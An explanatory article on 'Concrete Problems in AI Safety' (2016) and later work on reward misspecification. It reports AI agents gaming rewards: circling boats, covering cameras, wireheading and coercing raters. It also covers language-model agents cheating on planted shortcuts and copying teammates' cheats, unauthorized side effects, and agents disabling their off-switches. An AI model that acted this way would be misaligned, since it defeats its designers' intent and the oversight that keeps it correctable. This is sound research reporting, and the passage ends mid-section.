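# "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and the Problem of the Wrong Objective Function

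## What did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" propose?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a research paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané on accidents in machine-learning systems. It describes five research problems and sorts them by what went wrong in a system's design: the designers wrote down the wrong objective, they could not practically check the true objective often enough, or the learning process was flawed.

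Machine learning produces a program by adjusting it on data, without anyone writing its rules by hand. This training pushes the system to maximize a formal quantity called the objective function. In reinforcement learning, the system, called an agent, acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. The reward function produces these numbers and serves as the objective function. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, and training shifts the policy toward actions that bring more total reward. Designers can seldom express what they want, such as a clean office, as a number, so they reward a measurable stand-in, called a proxy, such as how little dirt a camera detects.

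### Origins and reception

Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano at UC Berkeley and Schulman at OpenAI, then a new laboratory. Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt had already spoken together with Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2015, when the grantmaker was investigating machine learning as a field (*A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, 2015).

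*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed AI accidents in terms of current techniques and chose problems on which people could run experiments straight away. Public debate about accidents at the time focused on superintelligent agents, machines far beyond human ability, with misspecified objectives. The best-known example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The paper argued that accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them led to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many AI researchers had received the focus on superintelligence poorly, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it a distraction from the real problems of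 existing AI. Amodei and his co-authors still expected the problems they chose to grow more serious as agents became more autonomous and their environments more complex.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that much of its material had forerunners. Steinhardt (2015), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, had separated ordinary engineering faults from dangers peculiar to highly capable AI. One ordinary fault was fragility when the data change: a program for finding names in text had 92% accuracy on one dataset and 58% on a superficially similar one. One danger peculiar to highly capable AI was "mis-optimization", in which a powerful system does harm by pursuing too narrow a goal. Steinhardt also gave a reason why bad goals should be harder to correct than bad beliefs. A system that has learned false facts will make wrong predictions and can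 notice them, but it may never encounter evidence that it has learned the wrong values. The 2016 paper divides its problems on much the same basis, since more data can fix a fault in learning but not one in the objective.

Much of the paper's treatment of oversight came from an essay on Christiano's blog "AI Control", which he describes in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also credits Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, though it describes MIRI's work as more philosophical. MIRI drew a similar contrast in a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In the talk, MIRI reasoned back from systems smarter than humans to research problems, and described the "Concrete Problems" agenda as more empirical,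 built around problems researchers could study with existing methods.

The paper came out on 21 June 2016. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) presented it as an answer to machine-learning researchers who wondered how much safety research was possible yet. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it "a milestone". MIRI's July newsletter called the agenda "very promising" and noted coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, said Open Philanthropy was "very excited" and disclosed that four of the paper's authors were its friends and technical advisors. This early praise came largely from people close to the work, including Krakovna and Karnofsky, whom the paper's acknowledgements thank for their help. The popular press mostly noticed how ordinary the examples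 were, as in Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016).

### The definition of an accident and the three-way test

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective function, are not careful enough about the learning process, or make other implementation errors. More broadly, an accident occurs when a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. A criminal who trains a system to break into websites does not cause an accident in this sense, because the harm is intended. Critics later objected to how heavily the definition depends on the designer's intention.

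To state the sorting rule, we can use R for the formal objective and V for what the designer wants, and assume that each assigns a score to any policy the system might follow.

- **Wrong objective function.** Take the policy that maximizes R, and grant the system perfect learning and infinite data. If that policy still scores badly on V, the fault lies in R.
- **Objective too expensive to evaluate often.** The designer knows V, or has some way to evaluate it, such as asking a person about a given situation. Each evaluation costs so much that the system gets only a few, and it extrapolates badly from them.
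- **Fault in learning.** R is right, in that a system with perfect beliefs would behave well. The actual system does harm because its data are scarce or badly chosen, because it must try things out to learn about them, or because its model is too limited to capture the situation.

Applying the rule means asking whether the harm would remain if nothing limited the system's learning. The damage alone doesn't reveal its cause. A robot may break a vase because its reward function ignores vases, or because it fails to recognize a vase of an unfamiliar shape, even though its reward function penalizes breakage. Further training would fix the second robot, but the first would only get faster at following a route that breaks the vase.

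The authors illustrate all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | Where the fault lies | How the cleaning robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective function | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective function | It earns reward when it sees no messes, so it disables its vision or covers the messes up |
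| Scalable oversight | Objective too expensive to evaluate often | It throws out a stray cellphone like a candy wrapper, because it can seldom ask people whether they have lost anything |
| Safe exploration | Learning | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Learning | It uses harsh cleaning materials in the office that worked well on factory floors |

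Side effects occur when the reward function omits something that matters, and reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a loophole in it. Krakovna summarized both problems as "mis-specification of the objective function", which is close to the wording that later became common.

### Scalable oversight and learned rewards

The cleaning robot's true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so designers use quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy on seeing the room or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals diverge from the true objective, which makes side effects and reward hacking worse, because a thorough inspection might have caught both. For this reason, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists scalable oversight among the wrong-objective problems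 "to a lesser extent". The paper therefore doesn't sharply separate wrong objectives from objectives that take too long to evaluate often.

The main framework that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes for scalable oversight is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. In one version, the episodes with visible rewards are a random sample. In another, which the paper describes as more interesting, the agent requests the reward where it would learn the most from seeing it. An agent could learn from only the episodes with visible rewards, but it would learn very slowly. The aim is to use the other episodes as well, so that the agent learns almost as quickly and reliably as if it saw the reward in every episode.

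One way to do so is to train a second model to predict the reward from the state of the environment, and to use its predictions when the true reward isn't available, giving them less weight where the model is uncertain. The agent can also learn which proxies are good and when. It might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed human evaluation well, and that a check for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well with less effort. Such an agent has a reason to keep its proxies accurate. Hiding a mess under the rug would please the user for the moment, but the user's reaction would then be a worse guide to the detailed evaluation that determines the agent's reward. This argument depends on the rare evaluations being reliable, because an evaluator who never looked under the rug would reward the agent for hiding the mess.

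The authors proposed to begin with simple control tasks, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, then to move on to Atari games and finally to tasks in which a human supplies the reward directly. A year later, Christiano and Amodei were among the authors of a paper that took the last step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the task's reward function at all. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it runs three processes side by side:

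1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximize the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared.
3. The reward model, a neural network, learns to predict these judgments.

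The link between rewards and judgments is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) is the predicted reward summed over clip A, then

P(person prefers A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

The probability is one half if the two sums are equal and about 73% if A's is one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model to give the choices people made the highest possible probability. Because people make mistakes, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that each answer was random. They trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

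Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat one standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The method also worked for goals that nobody had a reward function for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

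Another experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows how one failure can fall into two of the three categories. When they collected human comparisons only at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had never learned to judge. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns. The failure began with too few evaluations of V, which left the agent maximizing a wrong R.

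*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the approach into a general research direction, in which designers first learn a reward function from the user's feedback and then train an agent on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had also suggested other routes to oversight, including hierarchical reinforcement learning. In this method, a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it rewards for completing their parts. Sparse human feedback might then be enough for the top-level agent. The paper adds in a footnote that the sub-agents may fail to serve the top-level agent's goal, just as that agent may fail to serve the human's.

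### Safe exploration and distributional shift

An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will miss better options, so reinforcement learning includes exploration, which means taking actions that look worse than the best known one but yield information. Common methods pick an action at random now and then, or assume that untried actions are good. Neither method accounts for danger. The worst result in a video game is a lost score, but a real helicopter can hit the ground. Even a reward function that correctly penalizes crashes can't prevent the first one if the agent has to crash to learn about the penalty.

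Engineers often prevent dangerous exploration by hard-coding overrides, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and designers can list them, but doubt that anyone could write such a list for an agent running a power grid. The alternatives they review include optimizing for the worst case instead of the average, starting from human demonstrations, exploring in simulation, and exploring freely only where mistakes can be undone, as when a quadcopter flies high enough to be rescued. An agent could also ask a human before each risky action, but this runs into the problem of scalable oversight, since the agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to check.

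Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes that a system facing such a shift should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. The paper emphasizes the second requirement because systems typically fail without any warning. Some of its authors had seen this in their own speech recognizers, which were trained on clean recordings, did poorly on noisy ones and still assigned high confidence to their wrong transcriptions. A medical classifier with the same defect could give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no doctor would review the case.

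One statistical remedy weights each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. The estimates become very unstable when the two distributions differ greatly. The remedy also assumes that the relation between inputs and correct outputs has stayed the same, which nobody can test without labeled data from the new setting. If that assumption is false, the system may again fail without warning. Other proposals are less demanding, such as estimating only the model's error rate on new data, or training on many different distributions in the hope that the next one will resemble them. A system that detects unfamiliar input can ask a person, gather more information or switch to a cautious policy.

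In 2021, Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Hendrycks and Carlini. The paper groups research by how it addresses hazards: withstanding them, identifying them, steering the system, or reducing the dangers of deployment. Researchers can use this scheme without first deciding whether the objective or the learning was at fault, a decision the 2016 division always requires.

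## How does an objective function come to be wrong?

The same side effects and reward hacks recur across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for general causes and remedies instead of treating each case as one designer's mistake.

### Side effects

An objective function that scores only one part of the environment gives the same score whatever happens to the rest. An agent that maximizes it will therefore disrupt the rest if doing so raises the score even slightly.

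Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 0.1 for each step. One route takes four steps and breaks a vase, for a total of 9.6. Another takes six steps and avoids the vase, for a total of 9.4, so the robot takes the first route.

The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such possibility. The designer wants something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room may already reflect what people prefer. They therefore suggest an impact penalty, which subtracts reward whenever the robot changes the environment, whatever the change.

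The simplest impact penalty compares the environment with its starting state. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 points for each object, other than the box, that ends up different from how it started. Breaking the vase now scores 9.1 and sparing it scores 9.4, so the robot takes the longer route. But if a person moves a cup while the robot is working, the robot also loses 0.5 points for the cup unless it puts it back. Each extra step takes away 0.1 points, so the robot will undo the person's action whenever that takes fewer than five steps. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, produced this behavior in a simulated sushi restaurant. An agent with a starting-state penalty took a dish off the conveyor belt, which prevented a customer from eating it.

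A do-nothing baseline avoids this problem by comparing the environment with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The person would have moved the cup anyway, so the robot loses points only for the vase. But doing nothing can be harmful, as when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how designers represent the environment, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing.

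Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated a further problem, which they call offsetting. In their test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a change, and the agent keeps losing points for it. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

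Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing an agent's influence, which includes what it could do as well as what it does. They would prefer that a cleaning robot not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to use the water there. One measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future state of its environment. This is roughly the number of bits the agent could transmit to the environment through its choice of actions. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and giving it a key would increase it.

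Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, not how much it can change. A button that cuts power to a million homes offers two options, pressing it or not, so it adds only one bit. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives the agent maximum empowerment, though the notes may affect nothing. An agent penalized for empowerment might also destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

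Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that avoids several of these faults, called attainable utility preservation. Besides its main reward function R, the agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could still collect under the i-th auxiliary function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. Then

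penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s). The number λ sets how cautious the agent is, and scale(s) keeps the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so it brings a penalty even though nobody has mentioned vases. The comparison starts afresh at each step, so the agent doesn't keep paying for a vase it has already rescued.

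Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The full method passed all five tests. A version with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch, and a version with a do-nothing baseline put the vase back. Five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that many different goals depend on the same features of the environment. However, the successful agent planned with a perfect model of its world, and a version without one disabled its off-switch. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three limits of the original method: it has to compute the Q-values, it offers no principled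 way to choose λ, and it guarantees no particular failure rate. They adapt its penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models.

Language-model agents now have side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorized, and a program compares them with the changes the agent makes. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket that nobody mentioned. Agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

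That last figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. The benchmark counts the goal of these tasks as met whatever the agent does. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does what was asked and also something extra. SABench doesn't measure how much harm the changes would do.

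### Six sources of reward hacking

Reward hacking can occur even if a designer has thought of everything that matters, because the reward still has to come from some measurement. Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls one way an objective function can be wrong "partially observed goals". A robot can confirm that an office is clean only through its sensors, so designers reward it for what the sensors detect. Suppose there are five messes, and the robot loses 1 point for each mess it sees at the end. It also loses 0.2 points for each mess it cleans, so cleaning all five gives a total of −1.0. Covering its camera takes off 0.1 points and leaves no mess in view, for a total of −0.1. The robot therefore covers its camera. In theory, some reward function based on the robot's observations and actions would always match the true objective,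 but it is often too complicated to use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected solutions by AI systems, includes a similar case in which a video game agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations that made it appear to have succeeded.

An objective function can also go wrong because the system is complicated. Longer programs contain more bugs, and a more capable agent has more strategies for finding a bug that affects its reward. Abstract rewards introduce errors because a neural network may have to learn a concept such as "clean", and these networks can give very high scores to inputs that no person would rate highly.

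The best-known source of error is Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. A designer might notice that a robot cleans more on days when it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that such cases are hard to exclude. They call a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If the agent may follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. An agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

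Feedback loops are a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure reinforces itself. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, they get more clicks and seem even more popular, so a brief burst of interest can make one advertisement permanently dominant.

The last source of error is that rewards are computed inside the environment, in a sensor or a set of transistors that a capable agent could tamper with. Amodei and colleagues considered this tampering, called wireheading, particularly difficult to avoid. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

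### Proposed remedies

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offers ten preliminary remedies but links only some of them to particular sources. The other pairings below are based on how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Source it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Careful engineering: verify the code and isolate the agent from its reward signal | Complicated systems; rewards computed inside the environment | Some bugs will escape any check |
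| Reward capping: limit the maximum reward | Complicated systems, where a bug could pay out enormous rewards | The robot can still cover its camera |
| Counterexample resistance: train the reward model on misleading inputs | Abstract rewards | Misleading inputs are only one form of reward hacking |
| Adversarial reward function: a second agent looks for behavior that scores well but that people would reject | Abstract rewards; Goodhart's law | The checking agent has to be more powerful than the one it checks |
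| Multiple rewards: combine several proxies | Partially observed goals; Goodhart's law | One behavior may fool all the proxies |
| Reward pretraining: learn the reward function in advance, then fix it | Feedback loops; rewards computed inside the environment | The reward function can no longer improve |
| Model lookahead: use the present reward function to judge the agent's plans | Rewards computed inside the environment | The agent must plan with a model, and the present reward function may already be wrong |
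| Adversarial blinding: keep the agent from learning how its reward arises | Rewards computed inside the environment | The agent may still find a hack by trial and error |
| Variable indifference: stop the agent from trying to influence certain things, such as its reward function | Rewards computed inside the environment | Designers may pick variables that only partly capture what they care about |
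| Trip wires: plant a loophole and stop any agent that uses it | Any source, by detecting the hacking | A capable agent may recognize the trap |

The camera example shows that adding a second reward can block one hack and leave another open. Suppose a ceiling camera that the robot can't reach also counts messes, and the robot's score depends on whichever camera sees more. Covering its own camera now scores −5.1, so cleaning, at −1.0, is the better choice. But if the robot can push messes under a rug for a penalty of 0.1 each, neither camera sees them and the total is −0.5, which is better than the score for cleaning.

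### Evidence from trained agents

Six months after the paper, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described what became the standard example of reward hacking. Researchers had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. They assumed that an agent with a high score would finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

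Google DeepMind (2020) explained the result in terms of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", meaning that an agent loses whatever it gained if it goes back, so going in circles earns nothing. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It warned that the last approach could also fail, because an agent that learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might underrate the danger of doing so where the stakes are higher.

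Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit such faults more. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood sugar and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate "true" reward. In the main test, they increased the size of the agents' neural networks. In further tests, they varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

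Larger agents generally scored higher on the proxy, but in five of the nine cases their true reward fell, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving but left the people in the car stuck. Because of such jumps, good behavior by a small agent is weak evidence that a larger one will behave well.

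The kind of fault in the proxy also seems to have mattered. Four proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one did harm as networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area, and four did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and some depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The blood-sugar agent, for example, counts as a failure because it reduced patients' health risk at a higher cost. Still, reward hacking occurred in tasks where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, as expected from Goodhart's law.

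*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's capability. The proof doesn't cover designers who correct the objective as they go, and the paper acknowledges that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers can usually fix the objective.

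Faulty rewards remain common in robotics research. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods in which language models write reward functions and revise them after seeing how the trained robots behave. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On a benchmark's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned over 75% of the standard reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that hopped backward or rocked in place and earned about as much reward. Since these programs had learned nothing, the fault must be in the benchmark's reward function.

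### Cheating by language-model agents

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) measures how often current AI agents cheat when they get the chance. The benchmark covers ten categories of work, including mathematics, writing and software. In most of these, the researchers set a task that calls for honest work and planted a clue to a shortcut. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the answer. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Of the nine agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%.

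These scores don't estimate how often agents cheat in everyday work, because honest effort often had little chance of success. In one task, which was to count jigsaw pieces, the checker rejected the correct count and accepted only a planted number. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

Adding the words "Don't cheat!" reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. So for some agents, much of the cheating depended on the user not stating a rule, just as the box-moving robot's designer left out the vase. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and exploited fewer of those they found. This fits the trend that Pan and colleagues found in simulations, although developers also trained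 the newer models differently.

An explicit rule may not be enough when agents can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

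Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code still cheated. This may be because the code showed them how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

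Vaid's results show that the same faulty test can be nearly harmless or widely exploited, depending on what the agents have seen others do. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the difference didn't come from further training on a wrong reward. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how often an outbreak of cheating would start by itself.

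## How did "wrong objective function" become "reward misspecification" in AI safety courses?

Introductory courses such as AI Safety Fundamentals teach the problem of the wrong objective function as "reward misspecification" or "outer alignment". The first term goes back to the 2016 paper, in which Amodei and colleagues called side effects one of several "sources of mis-specified objective functions". They also used the word in its older statistical sense, in which a model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can match the data, like a straight line fitted to a curve. In 2016, "misspecification" could therefore mean a fault in the objective or in the learning. The courses adopted the first meaning after several other papers had regrouped and renamed the problems.

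### Specification and robustness

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In each one, an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent learns from a reward, R, but never sees the performance score, R*, which measures what the designers want, including safety. The paper classes an environment as a specification problem if R and R* differ, and as a robustness problem if they are identical, because the agent then only has to learn well.

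In the side-effects environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and a box blocks the direct path. The short route takes five steps and pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. It scores 45 on R, but R* subtracts 10 for the stuck box, leaving 35. A seven-step detour pushes the box sideways and scores 43 on both. An agent that learns perfectly from R will take the short route.

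Amodei and his co-authors had asked what a system would do with perfect learning and infinite data, a test nobody can run. Leike and his co-authors only had to compare the reward the agent sees with a hidden score, R*, but they could do so only because they had written R* themselves. They point out that in real applications R* exists only implicitly, in the designer's wishes. They accept that specification problems can seem unfair to the agent, since it never observes R*, but argue that such situations are likely in practice. The two standard reinforcement-learning agents they tested learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on R*.

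The specification problems include side effects and reward hacking, which Leike and colleagues call "reward gaming". They also include two problems that the 2016 paper did not list separately: getting an agent to neither seek nor resist interruption by its operators, and getting it to behave the same whether or not a supervisor is present. Safe exploration and distributional shift became robustness problems. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight because it was harder to build as a gridworld, so the middle category of the 2016 division disappeared.

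A year later, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind grouped safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, as *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* announced. Assurance covers monitoring and controlling systems in operation. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used the same three headings in a primer for policymakers.

Researchers still use the gridworlds, now with language models as the agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent averaged 46 points on a test of safe exploration and −34 on a test of distributional shift, although both count as robustness problems. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), agents whose instructions didn't mention safety had to learn from experience which actions were dangerous. The researchers also rewrote the grids as office tasks, such as a database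 migration.

Their hidden scores differ from the originals in two environments. In one, the agent can press a button that disables its own interruption. Leike and his co-authors treated this as a specification problem, but the 2026 experiment sets the hidden score R* equal to the reward R, which makes it a robustness problem by the original definition. The other environment, in which the agent can drink whisky that impairs its control, changed from a robustness problem to a specification problem. The same behavior can count as either kind of problem, depending on how researchers define the hidden score.

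### Outer and inner alignment

The gridworlds compare what designers want with what they reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) added a third element, the goal that the trained system itself pursues. Training selects a system by how well it scores on the training objective. The selected system may itself be an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This internal objective comes from training rather than from a designer, and training arrived at it because it produced good results on the training tasks.

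This leaves two gaps to close. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means making the machine-learning system's internal objective match the training objective. The first is called "outer" because the gap is between the system and the people outside it, and the second is called "inner" because the gap is entirely within the system.

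Suppose designers train an agent in mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. If the agent has learned the second goal and is put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it will navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door, even though the reward function was correct.

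Hubinger and colleagues treat such a case as a kind of failure under distributional shift, which connects it to the 2016 paper's third category. However, Amodei and his co-authors had mostly worried about systems that perform badly in new situations without detecting the failure, whereas the agent in the maze performs well at something nobody asked for. Hubinger's group described their work as speculative, and it was unclear how often trained systems would be optimizers.

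### Specification gaming

The 2016 paper had also said that an objective function can be "gamed". The gridworlds paper called this "reward gaming" and credited OpenAI's article on the boat-racing agent. The wider term, "specification gaming", became popular through *Specification gaming*, a 2020 essay by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues on DeepMind's website, which also explained the boat race in terms of reward shaping. They use the term for behavior that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a student copying another's homework to get a good mark.

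Four of the nine people who wrote DeepMind's essay *Specification gaming* had worked on the gridworlds, and a fifth, Vladimir Mikulik, had co-written the paper on inner and outer alignment. In the online discussion of the essay, one of its authors described it as an accessible introduction for machine-learning researchers that wasn't meant to present anything new, which may be why it suited courses so well.

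"Reward misspecification" appeared in the title of a January 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues, which studied nine faulty rewards. They say such faults arise because people want many conflicting things from a real task, so designers reward whatever is easiest to measure or optimize. They give the example of YouTube, which harmed its users' satisfaction by relying on watch time.

The 2022 paper also used the terms more carefully than the 2016 paper had. Amodei and his co-authors used "reward hacking" for both a way an objective function can come to be wrong and the behavior that results. In the 2022 paper, misspecification is a fault in the reward function, and reward hacking is what an agent does when it exploits that fault. A reward function can therefore be misspecified without being hacked, and in four of the paper's nine cases, larger agents did no worse than smaller ones by the true reward.

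### The course texts from 2021 to 2026

AI Safety Fundamentals began as AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course of eight weekly discussions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a very wide range of tasks about as well as people. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, designed the curriculum. In November 2021, the second week introduced the problem of outer alignment, which it described as the difficulty of writing reward functions for complex tasks. The reading on outer alignment was DeepMind's essay on specification gaming, and the reading on inner alignment was the paper by Hubinger's group.

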